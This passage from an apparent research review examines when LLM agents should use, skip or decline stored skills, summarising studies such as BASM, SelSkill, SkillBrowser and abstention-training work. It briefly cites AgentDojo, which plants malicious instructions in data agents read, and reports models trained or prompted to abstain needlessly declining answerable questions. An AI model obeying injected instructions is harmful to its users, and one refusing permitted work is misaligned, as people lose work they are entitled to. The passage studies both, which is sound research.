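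Comparing operations works somewhat better than comparing wording. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* used a language model to break tasks and candidate skills into basic operations, then reranked the candidates by how well they supported the operations each task needed. The success rate of the first-choice skill rose by 4.35 to 5.80 percentage points across three combinations of model and harness. With 23 tasks and three runs of each, that is only three or four more successes per combination. Comparing operations would not help with the kettle task, which involves the same operations as an ordinary refund.

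### A skill with its limits written in

One approach is to add the missing information to the skill itself, as written conditions for when it applies. *When Not to Imitate* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a skill written only from successes gives a model a procedure but no reason not to use it. The paper's alternative, Boundary-Aware Skill Memory (BASM), divides each skill into seven fields. The right-hand column shows how the refund-approval skill might look in this form.

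| Field | What it holds | Refund-approval |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What the skill achieves | Refund a customer's payment |
| Procedure | The steps | The four checks |
| Tools | The programs it calls | Payment search, refund |
| Applicability conditions | When the procedure is safe to use | A refund is the first remedy the shop owes |
| Risk cues | Observations that make a similar-looking task unsafe | The order record lists a warranty |
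| Avoidance rules | Actions to withhold in a given state | Do not issue a refund before offering a required repair |
| Recovery notes | A one-step correction after a failure | If the refund tool rejects the order, open the warranty terms |

The last four fields are the boundary fields. A language model writes all seven from logs of earlier runs. It takes the goal, procedure and tools from successful runs. If the logs contain a nearby failure, the model uses it as evidence for the risk cues, avoidance rules and recovery notes. A program then rejects any skill that has no risk cues or no avoidance rules.

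This last check ensures that every skill has a limit, but it also forces the model to write one when no failure has revealed it, so some limits will probably be guesses. The kettle example has the opposite problem, because the shop's logs contain no warranty order from which to write the cue.

When a new task arrives, the harness searches for skills using a combination of text similarity, shared tools and shared steps. It always shows the agent the goal, procedure and tools. To save space, it shows the boundary fields only if they overlap enough with the current state of the task. For the kettle, this rule could hide the cue when the agent needs it. The state contains nothing about a warranty until the agent opens the order record, and the cue might have prompted the agent to open that record.

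BASM also acts after the agent has read the skill. Before a tool call runs, a checker compares it with the boundary fields and blocks or revises the call if it violates one. If a step fails, a repair module adds the relevant recovery note to the agent's next instructions.

### The pull of the wrong tool

To study what the boundary fields do inside a model, Lin and colleagues sorted decision points into three task states. In the applicable state, the retrieved skill matches the correct tool and the agent should use it. In the inapplicable state, the skill looks similar but leads to the wrong tool. In the repair state, a step has just failed and the agent should correct it rather than repeat it.

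In the inapplicable state, they measured the wrong-tool margin at the point where the model is about to write a tool's name. A model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. The margin is

*m* = (highest logit of a wrong tool) − (highest logit of the correct tool or of declining to call one).

A positive margin means the model assigns the higher probability to a wrong tool. Each extra point multiplies the odds of the wrong tool by about 2.7.

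| What the model sees | Wrong-tool margin |
|---|---|
| No skills | 7.31 |
| Two ordinary skills | 10.71 |
| Ordinary skills and irrelevant filler | 6.60 |
| Ordinary skills and extra procedural text | 5.14 |
| Two skills with boundary fields | 2.26 |

Two ordinary skills strengthened the preference for the wrong tool, and adding boundary fields (BASM) reduced it to well below its level with no skills. Much of that improvement also appeared in two controls that matched the length of the BASM prompt. Compared with ordinary skills, BASM lowered the preference by 8.45 points, irrelevant filler by 4.11, and extra procedural text by 5.57. The procedural text therefore matched about two-thirds of BASM's reduction, which leaves 2.88 points for the meaning of the boundary fields.

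The margin also stayed above zero, at 2.26, which corresponds to odds of about ten to one in favour of the wrong tool. On average, the fields therefore reduced the bias toward that tool but did not reverse it. The rate of wrong calls fell as well, so the fields did reverse the bias in some cases.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the model used the boundary text. A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. At the decision point, the ratio of attention on boundary text to attention on the procedure was 0.15 in the applicable state, 1.23 in the inapplicable state and 1.81 in the repair state. The researchers then used a technique called attention knockout to block attention from the decision point to the boundary fields, without changing the prompt. In Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion weights, this raised the wrong-tool margin by 3.45 points. Blocking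 attention to the procedure, or to a random stretch of text of the same length, had no such effect.

This is good evidence that the small model used the fields to hold back, although the size of the effect is unclear. The paper reports that the knockout restored 69.4% of the difference between BASM and ordinary skills, but 3.45 points is only 41% of the 8.45-point gap between the published margins.

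In Qwen3-14B, the same knockout raised the margin by only 0.27 points, less than a tenth as much. Lin and colleagues suggest that a larger model passes the boundary information through more routes, so blocking one has less effect. The larger model may also depend less on the boundary text. Comparing the 14B model's margin with and without the fields would help distinguish these explanations. Lin and colleagues also ran every model with its thinking mode off, so none could reason in writing before choosing a tool. Most current agents do, and a similar skill may influence their choice more or less as a result.

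### Better results, but not always through restraint

Lin and colleagues tested BASM on 800 multi-turn tasks from the function-calling leaderboard BFCL and 168 tasks from AppWorld.

| Model | BFCL: no skills | BFCL: ordinary skills | BFCL: BASM | AppWorld: no skills | AppWorld: ordinary skills | AppWorld: BASM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.13% | 33.88% | 38.88% | 29.76% | 33.33% | 36.31% |
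| Qwen3-14B | 39.88% | 37.38% | 42.50% | 33.33% | 46.43% | 57.14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.50% | 46.75% | 46.88% | 62.50% | 66.07% | 76.19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 52.00% | 53.38% | 53.75% | 35.12% | 52.98% | 54.76% |

BASM had the highest score in every row. On BFCL, the two smaller models completed about 40 more tasks with BASM than with ordinary skills, but Qwen3-32B completed only one more and the largest model three more. On AppWorld, Qwen3-32B completed 17 more tasks with BASM than with ordinary skills, and the largest model completed three more.

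One quarter of the BFCL tasks withhold a function that the agent needs, which makes them the closest match to a near miss. Success on these tasks rose from 49.0% with ordinary skills to 51.0% with BASM for Qwen3-32B, but fell from 53.0% to 51.5% for the largest model. These are changes of three or four tasks in 200, so they show no clear effect.

The AppWorld gains are larger but harder to interpret, because BASM also repairs errors. In an ablation with Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, boundary fields without the repair module scored 29.17% and the repair module without boundary fields scored 25.60%, both below the 29.76% the model reached with no skills. The two together scored 36.31%. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from agents correcting their mistakes, which helps in a simulated app but comes too late once a refund has been sent. On BFCL, the fields alone reached 38.38%, almost as much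 as the full system.

A sentence about when to use a skill did much less on its own. When Lin and colleagues tested skills that had applicability conditions but no other boundary fields, Qwen3-32B scored 60.12% on AppWorld, worse than with ordinary skills or no skills. Most skill descriptions contain only this kind of condition.

The fairest comparison gave the agent either boundary fields or the same amount of extra procedural text. On BFCL, each version solved about the same number of tasks that the other failed, and on AppWorld BASM was slightly ahead. Success on ordinary tasks therefore gives little evidence that written limits are better than a longer skill. The evidence that they reduce misapplication comes mainly from the wrong-tool margin and from AgentDojo, a benchmark that puts malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. With Qwen3-8B, the share of successful attacks was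 8.0% without skills, 10.0% with ordinary skills, and 5.9% with BASM. BASM also reduced the agent's success on its own tasks from 41.0% without skills to 35.9%.

### How limits get lost

Written conditions can help only if the writer of the skill records them, and models often leave them out. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 24 groups of business tasks, each with five tasks for learning and five for testing. Each group has its own company rules, which the designers spread over the learning tasks and recombined in the test tasks. When agents could study the correct answers to the learning tasks, the skills they wrote raised average accuracy by 5.2 to 16.4 points. In two of four detailed case studies, however, the skills did harm.

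In the first example, from court administration, an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview had to work out what happened at a hearing and then record charges, deadlines and forms. It scored 73.9% when it repeated the learning tasks with its skill. On the test tasks, it scored 39.8% with the skill and 48.4% without it. The learning tasks came from particular jurisdictions, and the skill presented local practices as general rules. It listed some fees as never to be charged because they happened to be missing from several answers, and it treated a gap of about 30 days between dates as a standard deadline.

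The skill also left out the status of the case. One test task included a case that the court had postponed without a final order, so the clerk could not close it or charge for it. An agent that treats such a case as final gets the outcome, the charges, the system entry and the document all wrong. On this task, the agent scored 17.8% with the skill and 40.0% without it.

In the second case, an agent built on GLM-5.2 planned care for hospital patients. One learning task involved a patient with a potassium level of 3.2 and no symptoms of an irregular heartbeat, for whom the protocol set a routine follow-up at 08:00. A test patient had a level of 2.8 and did have symptoms, so the protocol required urgent treatment and a follow-up at 18:00. A skill that kept "08:00" without the conditions for using it gave the wrong time for the test patient. Average accuracy in this group fell from 64.3% without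 a skill to 58.9% with one.

Zhou and colleagues chose these cases because they were instructive, and each case used a different agent, so the cases show how limits disappear but not how often. A rule that has lost its condition can still fit every learning task, so repeating those tasks may not reveal the loss.

Jiang and colleagues provide a broader estimate. They had a language model classify 528 sets of runs, each covering the same task attempted with no stored experience, with a cleaned record of earlier runs, and with a skill written from that record. In 10.0% of the runs with a skill, the main problem was that the agent misapplied or ignored the skill's guidance. In many of these, the agent followed plausible advice mechanically or kept an assumption that no longer held. The classifier gave the same label to 0.8% of the runs without stored experience, which had no skill to misapply,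 so some of its labels are wrong. The category also combines misapplying a skill with failing to use it, so 10.0% is an upper estimate of either one among these runs.

Zhou and colleagues propose auditing every rule in a skill by having the skill's author state what evidence triggers the rule, which outputs it changes and when it stops applying. For refund-approval, the trigger is a request for money back on a charge, the output is a refund, and the rule stops applying when the order carries a warranty that requires a repair first. A good rule for the kettle would also specify where to look, such as "check the order record for a warranty before step 1". The agent can then find the exception even if the customer's message contains no sign of it.

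The most important limits belong in the description, because that is all the agent sees before it opens the file. Under the authoring practices in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, an agent may also change its method but should keep the requirements that the result has to meet. The shop's agent could then find a payment in a different way, but it could not approve a refund without finding the payment.

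### What a record of outcomes adds

A harness can also skip the written limits and keep the results. SkillApt outperformed a simplified alternative that used written limits, which favours this approach, although the test questions were short and all matched their skills.

A record of a correct outcome can also mislead an agent if it doesn't explain why the outcome was correct. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *After the Fix*, studied agents that failed at a task, received feedback and tried again until their work was accepted. They then tested each agent on a related task with a skill written from the failure alone, with a skill written from the whole episode including the accepted repair, and with no stored experience. Each row covers 100 pairs of tasks.

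| Target tasks | No stored experience | Skill from the failure | Skill from the repaired episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkingBox (insurance and consulting workflows) | 42% | 35% | 64% |
| APEX (banking, law and consulting), experience passed on as text | 47% | 44% | 45% |

In ThinkingBox, the repaired episodes taught the agent obligations that hold for every customer, such as opening a ticket before acting and closing it afterwards. In APEX, stored experience gave no overall benefit, and a repair could settle a choice in a way that was right only for the first task.

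One APEX case shows the danger. The second task asked the agent to value a business using mid-year discounting, which treats money as arriving halfway through each year. The skill from the first task described full-year discounting as approved by the user. The agent calculated the result both ways, with 5.5 years and with six, and submitted the six-year version. Agents with no stored experience passed this task, as did agents with experience from the failed attempt, but every agent with experience from the accepted attempt failed.

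The agent had both the right instruction and the right number, but it seems to have given more weight to the earlier approval. Zhang and Lin acknowledge that one case can't establish that the word "approved" caused the error. Their general point is sound: "Acceptance validates a source outcome, not the scope of its reuse." Fifty accepted refunds are evidence that refund-approval worked on those orders, but they don't establish that it works on a kettle.

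Outcome records also help in writing down where a skill does not apply. When Jiang and colleagues hid from the skill writer which earlier runs had succeeded, the skills were generally worse if the runs included failures. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on a set of command-line tasks, skills written from three successes and two failures gave a success rate of 74.6% when the runs were labeled as successes or failures, and 40.0% when they were not. Skills written from five failed runs did worse than no skill in all six combinations of agent and benchmark.

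Results reveal one thing that no condition in a file can: whether this model needs the artifact at all. Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026), in *Artifact Distillation*, had Claude Opus 4.5 solve problems and write down its methods for weaker models. Each artifact has a trigger that describes when to use it. The weaker model first sees only the triggers and picks the artifacts it wants, or none, and then receives their full text. With these artifacts, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved on two of the four kinds of problem:

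| Problem | Without artifacts | With artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the columns of two tables | 0.498 | 0.675 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.587 | 0.707 |
| Sorting words into hidden groups | 0.676 | 0.666 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.559 | 0.552 |

The two failures had different causes. For word groups, the most popular artifact contained advice to check whether the words share a hidden partner, as "bath" and "bed" share "room". The advice applied to many puzzles, but Haiku already made this check in 87% of its answers without help. The mathematics artifacts contained new techniques, but each suited so few problems that Haiku chose none of them in 75% of runs.

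Ozdayi and Wadhwa conclude that an artifact must both apply to many tasks and supply a step that the model would otherwise miss. They base this on 119 problems and on the artifacts that Haiku chose most often, so the conclusion is a reasonable hypothesis more than an established rule. If it is right, a written trigger can cover only the first requirement, because the second depends on the model and testing it requires running the model without the artifact.

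### An experiment that would decide between them

The refund examples show where each kind of evidence is likely to fail.

| Evidence | Subscription cancellation | Kettle under warranty |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | May miss the skill, because the wording differs | Suggests using the skill |
| Written conditions | Suggest using the skill if they describe the payment instead of the parcel | Suggest declining if the author recorded the exception and the agent checks the order record |
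| Past outcomes | Suggest using the skill if it has helped on similar cancellations | Suggest declining if an earlier warranty order went wrong and the harness can match the two |

Resemblance is a reasonable way to find candidate artifacts, but on present evidence it is the weakest reason to use one. It is still unclear whether written conditions or past outcomes are the better guide, because their supporters tested them on different tasks and models, and few of those tasks were deliberate near misses.

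A direct comparison would use one frozen suite of near misses, each with an in-scope twin that differs in a single fact, like the kettle and the toaster. All the methods would start from the same logs and the same procedure, and the agent would see one of five additions:

1. A similarity score for the current task and the training tasks.
2. Boundary fields.
3. The results of similar past tasks, with and without the skill.
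4. A generic reminder to check carefully whether the skill applies.
5. Extra procedural text.

Every version should be the same length, because filler alone lowered the wrong-tool margin by 4.11 points. The reminder is the most important control. If it prevents as many misapplications as the boundary fields do, the benefit comes from general caution, and the shop doesn't need to write separate limits for each skill.

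The designer should also separate near misses whose exception has already caused a failure recorded in the logs from those whose exception is new. Boundary fields and past outcomes should both help with known exceptions, so that group would show which of the two preserves the information better. Only the new exceptions can show whether either one helps an agent recognise a limit that nobody has run into yet.

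A moderately sized suite would be enough to detect a useful difference. If boundary fields prevent a misapplication that the reminder allows on 15% of near misses, and cause one that the reminder prevents on another 5%, Kotawala's formula gives 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.01) / 0.01 ≈ 150 near misses for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing known and new exceptions separately would take about 300. The tester should include at least one strong model with reasoning switched on, because the best evidence for boundary fields comes from small models that could not reason before they acted.

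## Whether rewarding restraint costs useful reuse

If the shop rewards its agent for not using refund-approval on kettles, press releases and everything else that isn't a domestic order, the simplest rule the agent can learn is to skip the skill whenever a task looks new. It would then also skip the skill on a subscription cancellation, where the skill helps. This worries researchers who value transfer, because AutoRefine's artifacts added about seven points on average outside the domain that produced them. Agents miss useful skills even without such a reward. Han and colleagues found that failing to open the relevant skill was a separate bottleneck from failing to follow the procedure.

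Those who value restraint reply that the two errors often have the same cause. An agent that can't tell which orders need the refund checks will run them on some kettle orders, which don't need them, and skip them on some subscriptions, which do. Training that teaches it the difference should reduce both errors.

Rewarding restraint can reduce useful reuse, but it doesn't have to. Suppose an agent scores how well a skill fits each task and uses the skill when the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces misapplication but increases missed use, while more accurate scores can reduce both. Suppose training cuts misapplication from 40% to 15% of out-of-scope tasks and raises missed use from 10% to 20% of in-scope tasks. If the untrained agent would also have missed 20% with its threshold raised enough to hold misapplication at 15%, the training only made the agent more cautious.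 If it would have missed 35%, the training made the agent better at judging where the skill applies.

### Training an agent to invoke or skip

SelSkill, the system in *Skill or Skip?*, trains an agent to choose whether to invoke or skip a skill at each point in a task. The researchers first compared 513 pairs of runs, one with access to skills and one without. Skills improved the result in 13.5% of pairs, made it worse in 8.4% and had no clear effect in the rest. In one harmful case, a user wanted to buy 100 shares at a limit price of $150. The agent opened a relevant skill for placing stock orders, looked up the current price of $227.16, used that price instead of the user's limit and ran out of money.

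To teach the choice, the researchers build pairs of runs that share everything up to the decision:

1. The agent attempts a training task while the system records its uncertainty about each next token, *H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*), where *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v*.
2. The system picks the three most uncertain points that follow a skill call and the three most uncertain points elsewhere.
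3. From each point, a temporary instruction makes the agent invoke the skill in some continuations and skip it in others. Both start from the same prefix, the record of the task so far.
4. The agent carries each continuation to the end. A success ranks above a failure, and the shorter of two successes ranks above the longer. If both fail, the system discards the pair.

These are the step-level pairs. The episode-level pairs are simpler: the agent attempts a task ten times from the start, and the system pairs a successful run with a failed one. Both kinds go into direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model to reduce

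*L* = −log σ(β[*r*(*y*⁺) − *r*(*y*⁻)]),

where *y*⁺ is the preferred run, *y*⁻ is the other, and *r*(*y*) is the log of how much more likely the model has become to produce *y* than it was before training. The function σ squeezes its input into the range 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the adjustment. For step-level pairs, the loss covers only the agent's next three turns, so that it bears on the choice and not on everything that followed.

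The ranking rule favours skipping, because a skill call that adds steps without changing the result ranks below skipping the skill. In a test of how to choose the branching points, invoking the skill ranked higher in only 24.1% of the pairs from uncertain points. About three in four pairs therefore trained the agent to skip, an imbalance that would worry advocates of transfer.

| Benchmark and agent | Success | Execution precision | Skill calls per task |
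|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, no skills | 78.9% | | |
| ALFWorld, skills without SelSkill | 75.8% | 70.9% | 2.55 |
| ALFWorld, SelSkill | 86.7% | 100.0% | 0.44 |
| BFCL, no skills | 14.1% | | |
| BFCL, skills without SelSkill | 18.5% | 44.0% | 0.73 |
| BFCL, SelSkill | 24.2% | 73.5% | 1.01 |

With Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, SelSkill beat the skill-enabled baseline by 10.9 points and the agent without skills by 7.8, and execution precision rose by 29.1 points. With Qwen3-14B on BFCL, success rose by 5.7 points over the skill-enabled baseline and execution precision rose by 29.5. The agent also called skills more often on BFCL after training, so the imbalance in the pairs did not simply suppress skill use.

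Execution precision is the share of attempted skill calls that are valid and run to completion. For example, a call to heat an object fails if the agent isn't holding one. Execution precision doesn't measure whether the skill suited the task, so an agent that ran all four refund steps on the kettle without an error would score 100%.

The researchers did not measure missed use. They do report success separately for games with and without a skill call, and the published percentages fit a test set of 128 ALFWorld games, which gives these counts:

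| Games | Skills without SelSkill | SelSkill |
|---|---|---|
| Used a skill and succeeded | 56 | 32 |
| Used a skill and failed | 20 | 1 |
| Used no skill and succeeded | 41 | 79 |
| Used no skill and failed | 11 | 16 |

Failures in games where the system used a skill almost disappeared, while failures in games where it used none rose from 11 to 16. Using a skill might have turned some of those 16 failures into successes. Rerunning those games with a skill would show how many.

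The trained agent's lead over the agent without skills is ten games, but some of that may come from generally better play, since the episode-level pairs also teach the agent how to finish tasks. Running the trained agent without its skills would show how much, but the paper doesn't include such a run. Episode-level pairs alone gave 75.0% success and step-level pairs from uncertain points alone gave 70.3%, compared with 82.8% for both together after one round of training. Telling the untrained agent to avoid unnecessary calls lowered success from 75.8% to 71.9%, so general caution reduced useful reuse here.

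### Unfamiliar tasks with unfamiliar skills

The researchers then gave the BFCL-trained agent new tasks and new skills without further training. In PopQA, the agent answers factual questions and can use skills that look up answers in Wikipedia. Overall accuracy rose from 61.0% with ordinary skill access to 62.9% with SelSkill. Skill use fell from 78% to 57% on questions about well-known subjects and from 94% to 87% on questions about the most obscure ones, while accuracy rose in both groups. The agent cut back more on the well-known subjects, where it needed skills less. Without skills, the model answered 42.2% of those questions correctly, compared with 9.6% of the most obscure ones.

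This is good evidence that restraint can be selective, although the remaining drop on obscure questions could include some missed uses. Results on Tau-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, give weaker support. Average success rose from 39.6% to 41.4%, but the entire gain came from the retail tasks, and success on the airline tasks stayed at 34.0%.

Neither benchmark has near misses. In a separate test on BFCL, the researchers added up to 50 irrelevant skills on subjects like music and fitness, and the agent almost never called them. That resembles not using the refund-approval skill when writing a press release.

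*SkillBrowser* comes closer to measuring both errors, though it doesn't train for restraint. Its agent searches for skills only when it decides it needs one. For each model, the researchers identified the tasks it solved only with the correct skill and those it solved with or without it. The accuracy changes below compare this agent with one that always loads the search results.

| Model | Loaded a skill where one helps | Loaded a skill where none is needed | Accuracy change where one helps | Accuracy change where none is needed |
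|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.9% | 66.5% | 0.0 | +9.8 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.3% | 77.4% | −1.2 | +3.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 84.0% | 88.2% | +8.2 | +3.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.3% | 45.1% | −26.2 | +5.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 43.4% | −48.3 | +3.7 |

The first three models lost little or nothing by loading skills selectively. Gemini lost about 68 of the 141 tasks where a skill would have helped and gained about 29 of the 772 where no skill was needed. GPT-5.4-mini lost about 38 and gained about 40. Both models loaded skills less often on the tasks where a skill would have helped than on the others, so their restraint was not selective, at least when the four benchmarks are pooled.

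These figures have limits. The selective agent also writes its own search queries, which changes what it finds. A load counts even if the agent loads the wrong skill. The groups come from single runs, so chance put some tasks in the wrong group.

Research on tools shows a similar difference between general caution and judging when a tool is needed. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) told models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy fell by 17.3 points for each call saved per task on easy tasks and by 42.4 points on hard ones, where tools were most necessary. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations before it answers. Across six models, the probe separated tasks that needed a tool from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96.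 Using the probe to guide tool use cut calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. If skills behave like tools, agents may have better information about when to use them than their choices show.

### Models trained to hand over the task

There is more research on training models to decline a task, as when the shop's agent passes a customer to a colleague, than on training them to decline only the artifact. Results from the first case can suggest what might happen in the second, but can't establish it.

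In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a question or delegate it to a stronger model. To make the labels, they had the original model try each question five times. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were, because multiple-choice answers are easier to guess.

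They compared supervised training with reinforcement learning. In supervised training, the model imitates the correct label, with or without a written explanation. Reinforcement learning gives it +1 for a choice that matches the label and −1 for one that doesn't. Because training can change what a model can solve, they tested each model's ability again afterwards and judged its choices against the new results.

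Models trained to imitate bare labels kept, on average, only 33.7% of their original performance in mathematics and 19.9% in science. With reinforcement learning, they kept about 100% and usually made better choices. For Qwen3-4B in mathematics, the macro F1 score, which averages the quality of the "solve" and "delegate" decisions, rose from 0.51 to 0.80. A test of restraint should also check for lost performance, because an agent that can no longer carry out a procedure cannot benefit from the skill.

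The choices also carried over to new subjects. With no training on code, models trained on mathematics or science chose among 722 Python problems:

| Model and training | Problems attempted | Solved on a single try | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, none | 100% | 56% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 83% | 58% | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B, none | 100% | 68% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 89% | 68% | 0.63 |

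On unfamiliar tasks, the trained models still attempted many more problems than they could solve, so delegating too much was not their main error. Transfer was weaker from mathematics to science, where Qwen3-4B scored 0.51 after reinforcement learning and 0.53 after one kind of supervised training. Yang and colleagues do not report needless delegation separately, and macro F1 can rise even when needless delegation increases.

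### When rewarded declining becomes a habit

Abstention training teaches a model to give no answer when it is likely to be wrong. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets and found that fine-tuning for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. One remedy is a three-value reward, such as +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. In *TruthRL* (2025), a two-value reward reduced abstention to nearly zero, while a three-value reward preserved it.

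The ternary reward can also push too far. The usual training method has a model answer the same question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces that answer. Suppose three of four attempts are wrong and the fourth declines, for a reward of *a*. The advantage of declining is

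[*a* − (*a* − 3)/4] / [√3(*a* + 1)/4] = √3 ≈ 1.73

for every *a* above −1. Cutting the reward for declining from 0 to −0.5 therefore changes nothing in such a group. *KARL* (2026) warns that these groups dominate early in training and can draw a model into an "abstention trap" before it has explored correct answers.

This helps explain a result in Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026). They retrained TruthRL models with rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 for declining, and the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. By contrast, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the size of the reward controls abstention effectively, and that moderate rewards reduce wrong answers without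 a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. A developer would have to test a model to know whether changing the reward will change how often it declines.

Models trained to abstain also decline some questions needlessly. Zhang and colleagues found that the original model had correctly answered about 16% of the questions that a TruthRL model declined. A prompt can have the same effect without any such training. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) report that telling models to answer only from the supplied documents made them decline many answerable questions about the game Minecraft. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports better refusals of unanswerable questions on two benchmarks that its model was not trained on.

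A model can be right to decline an answerable question. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. A model that declines a very hard mathematics problem therefore counts as overcautious even if it would have got the problem wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether abstention training makes a model better at choosing which questions to decline. They compared TruthRL with the original model plus an external confidence threshold, set so that both answered the same share of questions. When the threshold used a good measure of confidence, about 15% of its refusals were needless, compared with 16% for TruthRL. TruthRL made fewer errors mainly because training had improved its answers. A model trained only to answer correctly, with an external threshold added, had a lower error rate than TruthRL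 in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 points on average.

If the same is true of skills, the shop could train its agent to handle orders well and leave the decision about refund-approval to a separate threshold. It could then adjust the threshold when the cost of a wrong refund changes. Another approach trains the forecast instead of the refusal. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for correctness with a penalty based on the Brier score. For a stated confidence *q*, the reward can be written as

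*R* = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². That rises with *p*, so a model can't gain by choosing an answer it knows is wrong and honestly reporting zero confidence. Training fixes no threshold for declining, which leaves that choice to the user.

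### A test that could settle the disagreement

To test whether rewarding restraint reduces useful reuse, a suite needs some distant tasks where the learned skill helps, such as cancelling a subscription bought from the shop, and some where it doesn't, such as cancelling an identical subscription bought through an app store that handles its own refunds. If every distant task were of the second kind, an agent that never used the skill on unfamiliar tasks would get a perfect score on them.

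The test also needs skills that the agent never saw in training. Otherwise the agent can learn that refund-approval is usually worth opening and some other skill usually isn't, which is mostly what SkillApt learned. For example, an agent trained on skills for refunds and deliveries could be tested on a skill for expense claims, with tasks inside and outside that skill's scope.

The results should form a curve. If *s* is the agent's score for how well the artifact fits, then at each threshold τ

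missed use = share of applicable tasks with *s* < τ,

misapplication = share of inapplicable tasks with *s* ≥ τ.

Plotting the rate of missed uses against the rate of wrong uses for every threshold τ shows the agent's possible trade-offs. The area under this curve is 1 − AUROC, so a lower curve means the agent is better at telling where the skill applies. Many agents give no score to threshold, but a tester can still estimate the trade-off by stating different penalties in the instructions, counting how often the agent opens the skill over repeated runs, or adding a fixed amount to the logit for opening it.

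*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) used the last method on models that answer questions about images. Two training runs that differed only in random seed produced rates of unsupported answers 8.1 points apart. When the researchers adjusted both models to decline the same share of valid questions, the gap shrank to between 0.3 and 2.7 points, so comparing the models at a single threshold would have made a difference in caution look like a difference in ability.

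The tester should plot the rate of missed use against the rate of misapplication, with separate curves for near and distant tasks, before and after training. If advocates of transfer are right, the trained agent will miss more useful artifacts on distant tasks than the untrained agent does at the same rate of misapplication, even if it improves on near tasks. If advocates of restraint are right, it will miss fewer on both near and distant tasks. With 100 distant tasks where the artifact applies and a missed-use rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points, and 400 tasks would halve it.

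Two controls are necessary. The first is a three-way comparison like SkillBuffBench's. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) applies it to tools, running each task without the tool, with the tool required, and with the model free to choose. The second control is an agent that receives the same training in completing tasks but no reward for declining, because the TruthRL comparison shows how easily better answers can be mistaken for better restraint.

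No published study among those examined here meets all the conditions:

| Study | What the agent can decline | Distant tasks of both kinds | Artifacts new to the agent | Both errors at several thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Skill or Skip?* | A skill | Distant tasks, but no scope labels | Yes | No |
| *SkillBrowser* | A skill | Both kinds, but no graded distance | Yes, without training | One setting per model |
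| *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* | A skill | No | No, it needs past results for each skill | Success and use at three thresholds |
| Sun and colleagues | A tool | Both kinds, graded by difficulty | No stored artifacts | Accuracy and number of calls |
| Yang and colleagues | The task | Solvable and unsolvable tasks in new subjects | No stored artifacts | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | The task | No | No stored artifacts | Error rate and share answered |

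SelSkill's Tau-bench experiment would take the least work to adapt, because its agent already faces unfamiliar skills under airline and retail rules. A designer would have to label which tasks fall within each skill's scope, add tasks that fall just outside it, and run the trained and untrained agents at several thresholds.
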